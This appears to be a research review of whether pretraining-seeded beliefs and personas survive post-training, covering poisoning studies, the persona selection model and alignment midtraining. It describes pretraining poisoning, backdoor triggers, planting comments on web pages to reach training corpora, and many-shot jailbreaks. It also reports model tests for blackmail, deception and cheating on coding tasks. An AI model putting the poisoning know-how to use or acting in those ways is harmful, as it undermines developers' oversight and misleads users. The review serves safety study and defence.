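# Measuring whether pretrained beliefs and personas persist beneath post-trained behavior

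## What it means for a belief or persona to persist

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on trillions of words, mostly from the public web, and then train it further to answer questions as a helpful assistant. In the first stage, the model learns from true and false claims in the voices of many real people and fictional characters. Some of that text may be there on purpose. An attacker may post pages to bias future models, a developer may add documents that describe a well-behaved AI, and an experimenter may plant a false fact to track what happens to it. Researchers studying persistence ask whether such *seeded content* is still in the finished assistant when it no longer shows in ordinary conversation.

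An assistant that gives a neutral answer may have lost the pretrained belief or persona, or it may only have learned not to express it. Chat questions alone cannot distinguish these cases, so they may understate how much remains. This hypothesis is plausible on general grounds, but only experiments can support or refute it.

### How a model is made, and where planted text can enter

The stages of training are easiest to follow in the Olmo 3 models, because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released the data and intermediate versions for every step. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a *pretraining* stage of up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's weights, its billions of internal numbers, to make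 the actual next token more probable. This procedure does not distinguish true sentences from false ones. *Midtraining* continues in the same way on 100 billion tokens of selected material, much of it mathematics, code and question answering. A further stage lets the model handle longer documents and produces the *base model*.

*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example dialogues. In direct preference optimization (DPO), training on pairs of answers to the same request makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a checker scores them, and training favors those that scored well. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine. That imbalance is one reason to suspect that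 early content survives, but it isn't proof. Ettinger and colleagues also put instruction data and reasoning traces into the midtraining mix, so a comparison before and after post-training starts from a model already trained on some assistant-like text.

Planted text would most likely enter during pretraining. Pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, make up 76.1% of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion of these documents. Filters for spam, length, odd symbols, repetition and language cut them to under 39 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, which a classifier then graded for quality. The last duplicate filter deletes repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, roughly eighty words, so it would remove most copies of a long paragraph pasted into ten thousand pages. It would miss short or reworded passages. None of the filters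 checks facts, and there is evidence that comments left on web pages can reach training data.

### Belief and persona as working terms

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is and whether a language model can have one, but the experiments do not require an answer. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophical treatment of language agents, distinguishes accounts that define belief as dispositions to act and to form other mental states from accounts that also include dispositions to conscious experience. Experimenters can use only the first kind, because they can score what a model writes and record its *activations* (the numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token) but cannot score experience.

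Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned a definition of this sort into a measurement. They gave models cases with an unknown answer, for example a patient who might have kidney disease, and put 16 prompts to the model about each case. Some asked for a probability, some for a decision, some for a bet at stated odds. They then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision j the assumption was

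logit Pr(yes on j) = α_j + β_j · logit(z),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), α_j reflects how readily that prompt draws a yes, and β_j how strongly the answer depends on z. Having estimated z from some of a model's answers, they predicted the others. For highly capable models the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, while weaker models did much worse. A belief in this sense is a pattern across many answers, and no single question can establish it. The word also fits strong models better than weak ones, which is awkward, because researchers who pretrain models from scratch for an experiment usually train small ones. And the evidence in these cases sat in the prompt, so the result supports the concept of belief without showing that a claim learned in pretraining behaves the same way.

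*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *belief depth* for claims that training has put into a model's weights. A claim is deep to the extent that the model uses it in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents things it learned in the ordinary way. For example, a model that has deeply absorbed the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F will use that temperature when writing code for a smart oven, even if nobody asked about baking temperatures. Under the resulting working definition, a model believes a claim to the extent that its answers and actions fit the claim being true across many differently worded situations, and its activations represent the claim like other claims the model takes as true.

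*Persona* is a looser word. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, point out that nobody has defined it precisely for language models, and they use it to mean a behavioral disposition that a written rubric can score. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, define a persona as the set of traits, values and style that stays constant across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has a single persona, because they express the same values in both. Here, *persona* means a character the model can speak as, with consistent traits, values and beliefs.

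A model must do more than claim a persona's name for that persona to count as persisting. In *Personascope* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues used several methods to induce the character of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels, in OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The model introduced itself as Voldemort under every method. But when they asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version given biographical examples in the prompt refused, while the version given a two-sentence standing instruction offered advice in character.

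### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, gives the best-known account of how characters get from pretraining into an assistant. It builds on the older idea that a base model has to model whoever is speaking to predict the next line of a novel or a forum argument, so pretraining produces something like an author with an enormous cast of characters. On this account, post-training selects one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it.

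The formal statement of *the persona selection model* concerns probabilities. Pretraining leaves a distribution over the characters that the Assistant might be (helpful, rude, manipulative). Each training example, a request x with a desired answer y, then counts as evidence. In Bayesian notation, for a hypothesis h about the character,

P(h | examples) ∝ P(h) × ∏ P(y_i | x_i, h).

Post-training shifts probability toward characters likely to give the desired answers. The result is still a distribution over characters, and the prompt still conditions it whenever someone uses the model.

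The account predicts that other characters remain because multiplying a weight by small numbers shrinks it without making it zero, and later evidence can enlarge it again. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rude character starts at odds of 1 to 9 and that post-training cuts those odds ten-thousandfold, to 1 to 90,000. The character would almost never appear in ordinary conversation. If a prompt then contains twenty rude replies by the assistant, each twice as likely from the rude character as from its rivals, the odds rise by a factor of 2^20, about a million, and now favor the rude character by roughly 12 to 1. Marks and colleagues similarly explain many-shot jailbreaks, prompts that pile up examples of compliance until the model complies with a harmful request. They consider the strictest version of the view, that fine-tuning is only this kind of updating, somewhat too strong for the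 evidence.

Some of the observations by Marks and colleagues fit the account well. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without any chat formatting, it continued the text with the metadata of a programming notebook, much as a base model might. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that directions in the activations taken from early in pretraining still steer the finished model toward a character. Another result from Marks and colleagues fits less well. They wrote a prompt in which the user tosses a coin to choose between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one that it avoids, and let the model continue the user's words. It produced the side that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time, while its base model typically produced the two sides about equally often across many variants of the test. Post-training had changed how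 the model writes text that does not belong to the Assistant, so prompting it outside the chat format does not show the base model unaltered.

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) makes the companion prediction that a base model should already carry all the ingredients of the later assistant. Finding them there would not show that the unused ones survive post-training, and opinions differ on whether they do. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, a forum post, accepts that SFT makes an unwanted character less likely without necessarily erasing it, but questions whether RL selects in the same way. Another post, *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, likens the characters to traders who bet on the next word. It argues that post-training drains the funds of every trader except those who back the Assistant, until the model can no longer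 write other kinds of text, and it cites the decline of creative writing after post-training as a sign of this. The disagreement is about how far post-training cuts the odds of an unwanted character, which the theory does not specify. If each rude reply in the prompt doubles the odds of a rude character, fourteen replies undo a ten-thousandfold cut and about a hundred undo a cut of 10^30, but a large enough cut would require more replies than any prompt can hold.

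It also leaves open whether a seeded belief would affect everything a model writes or only what it writes as one kind of speaker. A novelist who thinks that water boils at 50°C will pass the mistake on to every character, while one who knows the correct temperature might still give the mistaken belief to a single character.

### Expressed, elicitable, represented

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher adds 50,000 generated pages to a pretraining corpus. The pages include reviews, repair-shop diaries and forum threads, all written on the assumption that Kestrel printers are more reliable than Dunmore printers (both brands are fictitious). The researcher pretrains one model on this corpus and a *control model* on the same corpus without the added pages, then gives both models identical post-training. The table shows the share of trials in which each model favors Kestrel.

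| Way of asking | Base model: seeded / control | Assistant: seeded / control | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 80% / 50% | 56% / 50% | 0.20 |
| Answer with its first words supplied | 84% / 52% | 76% / 52% | 0.75 |
| Purchase order for an office, equal prices | 70% / 50% | 62% / 50% | 0.60 |

The *retention ratio* is the gap between seeded and control models after post-training, divided by the same gap before it. For the direct question, the gap was 30 points before post-training and 6 after, so the ratio is 0.2.

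Content is *expressed* when it shows in ordinary answers. An experimenter who asked only the direct question would report that post-training had removed four-fifths of the effect. But the assistant may only have learned to write that both brands make dependable machines, which would make its direct answers more alike and change nothing else. The purchase order is also an ordinary request, and there the planted claim still shifts orders by 12 points. Whether content counts as expressed therefore depends a good deal on the question asked.

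Content is *elicitable* when it shows only under special prompts or after further training. For the table's middle row, the experimenter wrote "The more reliable brand is" at the start of the answer and let the model continue, a technique called *prefilling*. A sufficiently leading prompt will get praise for Kestrel out of any model, so only the gap between the tested model and the control model counts. Real experiments may come out differently from this invented one. If all three ratios were near zero, the chat question would not have understated how much persisted.

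Even then the content might be *represented*, meaning that an experimenter can read it from the activations. A *truth probe* is a simple classifier trained on activations to separate true statements from false ones. It might classify "Kestrel printers break down less often than Dunmore printers" as true in the seeded model but not in the control. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the content may be represented in a form the probe does not detect.

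A model can represent content that doesn't influence its behavior. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared probes with the models' own answers in six base models and their post-trained versions. For statements with and without negation, probes recovered the truth at or near the ceiling in every model, but the answers of several base models did not reflect it until after post-training. On another task, judging whether a human or an AI had written a German text, the probes again did well and the answers did poorly, but post-training lowered the answers' sensitivity on average (by 0.34 on d′, a scale on which zero is chance). Post-training can therefore strengthen or weaken the connection between a representation and the answers. In the printer case, a positive probe result would not show whether the planted claim affects behavior. The experimenter could test this by shifting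 the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the purchase orders change.

### When the seeding happens

Experiments also differ in the point at which the planted documents enter training, and this decides what a result can mean.

Seeding in pretraining, followed by post-training, comes closest to the situation of an attacker on the open web. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For two of them, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. All the models then received the same SFT and DPO, so any remaining difference between them had survived post-training. Each model took about 20,000 hours on high-end H100 chips, which is why such studies are rare and use small models.

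Seeding in midtraining, followed by post-training, takes much less compute because the experimenter can start from an existing pretrained model. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, researchers inserted 230,000 of the documents from Tice and colleagues between the pretraining and the reasoning-focused post-training of a model similar to the company's o4-mini. They left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. This also directly tests whether seeded content survives post-training, but only for content added after pretraining. Minder and colleagues tested whether timing matters by giving 3-billion-parameter models the same synthetic reflections either throughout pretraining or only at its end, with identical post-training. Reflections given throughout pretraining had a larger effect on the values that the models followed, while those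 given only at the end were at least as effective at making the models resist jailbreaks. Results from midtraining therefore cannot be assumed to apply to pretraining.

Many studies instead fine-tune an assistant that has already been post-trained. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 generated documents that asserted a false fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. No post-training followed, so the study did not test whether the planted fact would persist through it. Such a study tests detection methods, because the experimenter knows which fact was planted and can check whether a prompt, a debate or a probe reveals it. If a method succeeds, that is a reason to trust it on recently trained content, but it may still miss content learned early in pretraining, before trillions of tokens of further training.

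## Pretraining experiments that compare models before and after post-training

The most direct test of persistence follows the printer example. An experimenter trains two models from scratch, one with seeded content and one without, and scores both before and after identical post-training. Any difference between the finished assistants then comes from either the seeded content or chance variation between training runs. Researchers studying a commercial model cannot separate causes this way, because they rarely know what its pretraining text contained.

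### The first experiments and the retention ratio

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to test planted pretraining text with this design. Earlier experiments had simulated such attacks by fine-tuning already pretrained models. Zhang's group pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, about 5% of a full run for that model family, and drew 0.1% of the tokens from attack documents. They then trained the models with SFT and DPO.

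In the attack closest to a planted belief, the documents favored one of two rivals (HP over Epson printers) or got a comparison wrong (Mont Blanc taller than Mount Everest). For each of 100 such pairs, the experimenters generated 50 questions, put 40 into the training text and kept 10 for testing. After post-training, the poisoned models still favored the planted side more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. Another attack taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger string. Post-trained models wrote gibberish in up to 100% of their replies when the trigger was present, but their text was otherwise indistinguishable from that of clean models, so a default chat evaluation would have missed the attack. However, a trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests had no measurable effect on safety after post-training.

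For the base models, Zhang and colleagues reported only sample outputs, so their results establish that planted content can persist but not what share of it does. Later studies scored the models at both stages, and from such scores one can compute the retention ratio:

R = (S_after − C_after) / (S_before − C_before)

Here S is the seeded model's score, C is the control model's score, and the subscripts show whether the score is from before or after post-training. A ratio of 1 means the whole gap survived, and a ratio of 0 means none of it did. The ratio exceeds 1 if post-training widens the gap and is negative if post-training reverses which model scores higher.

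The control has to be measured both before and after post-training because post-training changes every model's score, seeded or not. The ratio becomes useless when the gap before post-training is close to zero, since dividing by a tiny number can produce almost any result. In that case it is better to report the two gaps without the ratio.

### Matched prompts and the likelihood of two answers

A base model has no chat format, so experimenters usually give it a question as plain text that ends where the answer should begin. A post-trained assistant receives the question as a user's message, often after a *system prompt*, a standing instruction that sets up the conversation. If the wording, format and system prompt all change between the two measurements, the score can change for reasons unrelated to post-training.

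*Layer of Truth* (2025) gives a small example of how much question format can matter. The paper continued pretraining existing models on text with false answers. One model had correctly answered "puck" in every format beforehand, but afterwards it answered "ball" when the question was direct or true-or-false. An experiment that used a direct question before post-training and another format afterwards could therefore record a loss of the planted answer that post-training had not caused. A control model doesn't fully solve this problem, because the seeded model may give the planted answer in only one format while the control never gives it.

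Written answers have a further weakness, because a noncommittal reply about two printer brands can hide a preference. The experimenter can instead supply two ready-made answers, identical except that the brand names are swapped, and compute how probable the model considers each of them. For an answer a to a prompt x, the log-likelihood is the sum over its tokens,

log P(a | x) = Σ_t log P(a_t | x, a_1 … a_(t−1)),

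and the margin between the planted answer a and its rival b is

m = log P(a | x) − log P(b | x).

Longer answers tend to have lower likelihoods, so when the answers differ in length, experimenters divide each answer's summed log-likelihood by its number of tokens. *Assert, don't describe* (2026), a study of how the wording of documents shifts models' reasoning about animal welfare, does this and then reports the share of questions on which the favored answer is likelier, along with the average margin. The share changes only when a margin crosses zero, while the average margin also changes when a model goes from strongly preferring the rival answer to slightly preferring it.

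Sampled answers can hide such shifts because a small change δ in the log-odds of an option that a model picks with probability p changes p by only about p(1 − p)δ. A change of 0.1 moves an even choice by 2.5 percentage points, but a choice the model already makes 99% of the time by only 0.1 points. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests whether a judge model's traits pass to a model that trains on its scores, reports shifts of about this size in preferences between animals. In one comparison, a log-odds shift of 0.099 predicted a change of 0.012 in the share of choices. In another, the shift was larger, 0.121, but it occurred on prompts where the choice was already settled, so only the order in which the model mentioned the animals changed. An animal's name had a log-likelihood between −16 and −23 as the first word of an answer, or roughly one chance in nine million to one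 in ten billion, so its probability could double without anyone noticing in sampled text.

Written answers are even less informative when the model is small. Minder and colleagues found that their post-trained models, asked to answer a multiple-choice question with a letter, picked whichever option came first about 95% of the time. They therefore presented each question four times, rotating the options so that each appeared once in every position, and summed each option's log-probabilities to cancel out the preference for the first position. When they scored a much stronger model with 35 billion parameters both ways, the results were nearly the same (92.5% correct by likelihood, 90.8% by written letter), so the method makes the most difference for the weak models that researchers can afford to pretrain.

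If the planted answer becomes more probable but the assistant still writes that both brands are fine, the content is elicitable but not expressed in the assistant's behavior. The likelihood comparison also needs a control model, because one brand name may be more common in ordinary text.

### Documents about aligned and misaligned AI

The pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues comes closest to the full design. Their test has 4,174 scenarios in which an AI must choose between two actions. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values. They generated thousands of documents about AI systems in similar situations for each of the 2,671 scenarios they derived from articles and podcasts about AI safety. They generated none for the other 1,503, which they derived from a textbook, so these scenarios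 test whether an effect extends beyond the situations in the documents.

They compared four models. The unfiltered model was trained on ordinary web text, including discussion of AI. For the filtered model, they removed most of that discussion with a blocklist that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents. For the other two, synthetic documents made up 1% of the training data, describing badly behaved AI in one case and well-behaved AI in the other. Post-training consisted of SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on about 270,000 pairs of answers. The table gives the share of article-based scenarios in which each model chose the misaligned action.

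| Pretraining text | Base model | Assistant, no system prompt | Assistant, "You are an AI assistant" | Assistant, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| With misalignment documents | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| With alignment documents | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |

All the base-model prompts told the model that it was an artificial intelligence, so the closest chat condition is "You are an AI assistant". With that prompt, the gap between the model with alignment documents and the unfiltered model fell from 44.7 − 9.2 = 35.5 points before post-training to 41.0 − 12.4 = 28.6 points after. The retention ratio is 28.6 / 35.5, or 0.81. For filtering, the unfiltered model carries the content and the filtered model is the control. The gap between them fell from 13.8 to 9.6 points,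 a ratio of 0.70. Scores varied with question wording, and if those errors are independent, the uncertainty is about 0.08 on the first ratio and 0.2 on the second. The base and chat prompts are also an imperfect match, because the base prompts broke off where the answer letter belonged and the chat prompts did not.

Using the results without a system prompt would overstate how much post-training removed. In those results, the gap due to filtering is 4.1 points, or 0.30 of the base gap, which would imply that post-training had removed 70% of what the model learned from ordinary writing about AI. More than half of that apparent loss comes from no longer telling the model that it is an AI. That statement raises the unfiltered model's rate by six points and barely affects the filtered model's, as one would expect if the unfiltered model had learned unflattering things about AI systems in particular.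 This supports the idea that default chat evaluations understate persistence, but only modestly, because each gap has an error of about two points and a plain question did reveal most of the effect of the alignment documents.

On the textbook scenarios, the ratios with the matched prompt are 0.87 for the alignment documents and 0.73 for filtering, so the models did not just memorize what to do in particular situations. They may still have learned something fairly narrow. When Tice and colleagues instead added fiction about kind and steadfast AI companions during midtraining, the base models' choices improved much less.

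Before post-training, the model with misalignment documents was six points worse than the unfiltered model. Afterwards it was better under every system prompt, by 14 points with the matched one. This reversal gives a retention ratio of −2.3, which is hard to interpret. On the textbook scenarios, the gap before post-training was half a point, too small for a meaningful ratio, but the finished model was again clearly better, at 19% against 39% for the unfiltered model.

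Tice and colleagues suggest, drawing on earlier work about toxic text, that a model trained on a lot of bad behavior early on represents it more distinctly, which makes it easier for post-training to target. That is possible, but there are two reasons for caution. First, this model's misalignment rate had already dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, while it was still training on misalignment documents at the same rate, and nothing in the set-up obviously explains the drop. Second, the control may be partly responsible for the result. The control was the unfiltered model, whose pretraining came from an earlier project and which showed the strongest bias toward one answer position. Every question appeared in both orders, so a model that always picks the same position scores exactly 50%. Position bias therefore pulls a score toward 50% and can make a model look more misaligned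 than it is.

The models seeded later allow a cleaner comparison because they start from the same pretrained model as the control. Tice and colleagues added the synthetic documents either during midtraining or in a short extra stage after it. With misalignment documents, the base models reached misalignment rates of 67% and 74%, far above the control. After post-training they were still worse than the control, but only by about six points, which gives ratios of 0.26 and 0.23. For alignment documents added at the same points, the ratios are 0.54 and 0.61. Post-training pushes every model toward acceptable behavior, so it presumably counteracts the misalignment documents and reinforces the alignment documents. A developer who seeds good behavior may therefore keep more of the effect than an attacker who seeds bad behavior, at least for conduct that post-training also addresses.

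The retention ratio also depends on whether it is computed in percentage points or log-odds. For the model that read alignment documents last, retention is 0.61 in percentage points but 0.32 in log-odds. The base version of that model chose the misaligned action only 0.9% of the time, and near zero, a change of a few percentage points is a large change in odds. For the model that read alignment documents throughout pretraining, the two scales nearly agree (0.81 and 0.77). A single figure for how much persisted is trustworthy only if it is similar on both scales.

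The alignment documents had a lasting effect on how the models predict an AI will act in a dangerous situation, but almost none on broader personality traits. Tice and colleagues tested these traits with about 8,000 multiple-choice questions on the five standard personality dimensions and on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. In base models, the documents lowered Machiavellianism and psychopathy but made little difference to the five standard dimensions. Post-training removed most of the differences in the negative traits. Some psychopathy scores remained elevated, but they depended heavily on the prompt, and Tice and colleagues call them inconclusive. Post-training may have overwritten the personality effects, or it may have trained every model to give the same polite answers to questionnaires, and these scores aren't enough to tell which.

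### Product preferences planted in web comments

An attacker usually cannot add a billion tokens to somebody else's corpus, but anyone can post comments under web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such a comment would reach a training corpus. They multiplied three probabilities: that a page has comments, that the comment survives the conversion of the page to plain text, and that the page then passes the filters,

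P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

For the first factor, they looked for comment systems on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. For the others, they replaced real comments in saved copies of pages with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the tools used for Olmo 3. They posted nothing to the live web. By this estimate, about one attempt in 750 succeeds, so an attacker who wants 250 planted documents, the number earlier work found sufficient for a backdoor, would have to try slightly under 200,000 pages.

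The estimate may be too high because the first factor includes pages whose comment systems require an account. In the platform survey by Graf and colleagues, only about 23% of the pages with comments accepted posts without an account. A more elaborate pipeline would also remove some planted claims. About two-thirds survived when they had a language model paraphrase the pages, as some developers do to clean up web text.

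Graf and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with planted text that favored Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They wrote 60 questions and answers for each pair of names, used 40 for training and kept 20 for testing. After pretraining, they applied SFT on safety and chat data to all models. Their score is how often a model assigns a higher likelihood to the answer that favors the planted name than to the same answer with the names swapped. Each cell in the table gives the percentage-point gap in this score between the planted model and a clean model of the same size, before and after SFT, with the retention ratio computed from the two gaps in brackets.

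| Model size | 0.001% of tokens planted | 0.01% planted | 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 → 1.8 (0.60) | 9.5 → 5.5 (0.58) | 18.6 → 7.4 (0.40) |
| 150 million | 4.7 → 3.1 (0.66) | 16.0 → 5.3 (0.33) | 20.1 → 5.6 (0.28) |
| 260 million | 6.5 → 4.2 (0.65) | 15.1 → 2.9 (0.19) | 19.6 → 4.9 (0.25) |
| 709 million | 11.1 → 1.5 (0.14) | 17.6 → 2.7 (0.15) | 20.7 → 0.9 (0.04) |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 → 2.3 (0.21) | 18.7 → 3.3 (0.18) | 19.0 → 2.6 (0.14) |

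At the highest rate, retention falls from about 40% in the smallest model to under 15% in the two largest. At the lower rates, the largest model retains around 20%. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, planting a hundred times as much text increases the gap after SFT only from 2.3 to 2.6 points.

The lower rates are probably more realistic. The inclusion estimate implies that an attacker who tried every page would plant a comment in 0.13% of documents, but a comment is a small part of a page. If the average page had a thousand words, planted text would make up about 0.005% of the corpus.

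Comparing likelihoods is a sensitive measure, but it still detected little in the larger models, which suggests that such measures don't always detect what ordinary answers conceal. However, each base model saw test questions in the plain-text format of its own planted documents, while the fine-tuned models saw them in a chat format. The preference may have stayed tied to the plain-text format, and larger models may separate formats more cleanly. In the largest model, the effect of planted text without question and answer labels fell from 18.2 points to −0.3, while the effect of text with "Q" and "A" labels fell from 19.3 points to 2.2. Both results fit this explanation, but they also fit simple forgetting. Testing the fine-tuned models in the original plain-text format would help distinguish the two. The tables have no error bars, so gaps of one to three points may also be noise.

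### A persona that shows mainly after fine-tuning

In the experiments on AI documents and web comments, post-training either didn't target the seeded content or worked against it. Minder and colleagues' method, Synthetic Persona Pretraining, instead includes post-training designed to bring the content out. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on matters such as honesty, autonomy and harm. A language model then added first-person comments based on this constitution to about 10% of the pretraining documents. The comments average 53 tokens and make up 0.55% of the training text. A special marker precedes each comment so that the model being trained can learn to associate the comments with a particular speaker.

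All models, including the control without any comments, then received the same SFT on 300,000 single-turn conversations. The same generator produced the answers, which expressed the same constitution. The control therefore also learned the persona, but only at the end of training.

At the 3-billion-parameter scale, the two models scored similarly before fine-tuning. On a test where one of four actions complies with the constitution, the model with comments throughout pretraining scored 52.1% and the control 49.3%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). After fine-tuning, the scores were 66.7% and 55.2%. On a separate set of moral dilemmas, the model with comments chose the risky action less often than the control, by 2.8 points before fine-tuning and 18.2 points after. Dividing the gap after fine-tuning by the gap before it gives retention ratios of 4.1 and 6.5, but on both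 tests the gap before fine-tuning is small and uncertain.

Minder and colleagues warn that they used different prompts for base and chat models, so part of the growth might come from the prompts. As a partial check, they tested the finished models without the chat format, using a plain-text dialogue that began with five factual questions and answers. The seeded models kept their lead on both tests, so the chat format alone doesn't account for the difference. However, the base models had received a different prompt.

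Their explanation, which they call *persona binding*, is that fine-tuning attaches the assistant to a character the model has already learned. To test it, they repeated the SFT with the same requests but used the original answers from public datasets, which do not express the constitution. The seeded model then showed no extra advantage on the moral dilemmas. An evaluator who tested only this version on the dilemmas would have concluded that the pretraining comments had no effect, yet training on the first set of answers had brought out a large effect from the same base model. This is good evidence that content can remain available to later training without showing in the model's behavior. It is weaker evidence about the assistant trained on the ordinary answers, because a disposition that needs a particular kind of training to appear may have no influence before that training.

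Minder and colleagues better isolated the contribution of pretraining by removing every fine-tuning example that cited a chosen article of the constitution. They then gave the finished model requests that would normally call for that article. The seeded model still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate, averaged over five articles. The control model never cited it, since it had never been trained on the article. The citations appeared in ordinary answers, so the seeded model expressed the content without special elicitation.

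The amount of safety data in the fine-tuning had little effect on retention on the main tests. The experimenters varied its share from none to 60%, and the models with comments throughout pretraining kept their lead on the constitution test and the dilemmas in every mixture. The share of safety data mostly affected how well the models resisted jailbreaks.

### Single runs, small models and light post-training

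The error bars in these studies don't account for variation between pretraining runs. Tice and colleagues calculated theirs from eight ways of presenting each question, and Minder and colleagues from resampling the test items. Neither group repeated the pretraining with a different random seed, which would change the starting weights or the order of the data. Two models trained on the same text can differ somewhat, and without repeated runs nobody knows by how much. The runs weren't repeated because pretraining is expensive. One of Tice's models takes around $35,000 of computing, and one of Minder's larger models takes about 6,300 hours on high-end chips. Graf's largest model needed only about nine hours on four machines, so repeated runs would be practical there. They would also be most useful there, because the gaps after SFT are so small. Even a few extra control models would indicate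 how large a gap chance alone can produce.

This problem affects some findings less than others. Tice and colleagues trained six models with alignment documents, varying when the documents were introduced and whether the rest of the text was filtered. With the matched prompt, all six finished between 11% and 20%, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model and 31% for the filtered model. These six models do not replace repeated runs, but chance is unlikely to have favored all of them. The model trained with misalignment documents behaved surprisingly well, but that result comes from a single pretraining run, and the two models with later seeding did not reproduce it.

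The effect of model size is unclear. Larger models retained less of Graf's planted product preferences, while Minder's advantage on the moral dilemmas grew from 2.2 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 18.2 points in the 3-billion-parameter one. However, the larger of Minder's two models was also trained on five times as much text. The two studies also differ in what they planted and in whether post-training reinforced it. A more capable model may be better both at learning a consistent character and at learning that the assistant should not take sides between car makers. If so, there is no general answer to whether larger models retain more. None of the models in these studies has more than 7 billion parameters, and extrapolating to commercial systems would be a guess.

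Post-training was light as well. Tice's SFT used about 4 billion tokens, under 1% of the 550 billion in pretraining and midtraining, and Minder's used about 145 million, or 0.03% of the pretraining text. Graf and colleagues used only SFT, and none of the pretraining studies included reinforcement learning. Some developers now use a comparable amount of computing power for reinforcement learning and pretraining. Tice's safety examples dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than AI systems that deceive or seek power. Post-training aimed at those behaviors might have closed more of the gap. It could also have made the finished models look alike on the test questions without removing other differences.

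The effect of heavier post-training varies. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews experiments with seeding in midtraining. In one, the effects of seeding lasted through reinforcement learning, but in another they tended to disappear when the model learned to reason at length before answering.

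## Tests after reasoning training and on agent tasks

The effects of seeding lasted through reinforcement learning in Anthropic's experiment but tended to disappear in OpenAI's. Both companies tested conditions that the small pretraining studies leave out. Developers of leading models use long reinforcement learning to teach them to reason before they answer, and customers use many of the finished models as *agents*, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as an email account or a code editor. A seeded belief that survives light fine-tuning and shows on multiple-choice questions might make no difference after reasoning training or in agent tasks.

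### OpenAI's reasoning model

OpenAI's researchers compared three versions of their o4-mini-like model. They midtrained one on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI systems, and another on the same amount of text about badly behaved ones. The third, the baseline, got neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. They performed about equally well on science and programming tests, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain any difference in conduct.

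On Tice's multiple-choice scenarios, the finished models still ranked in the expected order, with the model trained on alignment documents ahead of the baseline and the one trained on misalignment documents behind it. The gaps were smaller than Tice's, and all three models chose the aligned action much more often than Tice's models had. The gaps were even smaller on the textbook scenarios, which are less closely related to the documents.

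The chat tests included compliance with OpenAI's written rules for its models, deception in conversations drawn from real ChatGPT use, and a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone. Models trained on alignment documents and models trained on misalignment documents scored about the same on all but two of the chat tests. Those trained on alignment documents did better on blackmail, and those trained on misalignment documents did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. The agent tests measured covert rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks. The three versions' average scores on the agent tests did not differ significantly.

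Both midtrained models, even the one trained on stories of AI systems misbehaving, did at least as well as the baseline on every chat test. OpenAI's researchers suggest that documents of either kind made alignment failures more salient, which may have helped the model learn good behavior during RL. If so, anyone comparing a seeded model with an unseeded control would mistake an effect of the documents' topic for an effect of their message. Comparing two models seeded with opposite messages avoids this problem, and that comparison showed that little effect of the message remained outside the multiple-choice questions.

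One possible explanation is that reasoning training removed what the documents taught, but the multiple-choice results show that at least some of the content survived. Scores on nearly all the chat tests also rose during RL in every version, and this rise was larger than any effect of the documents.

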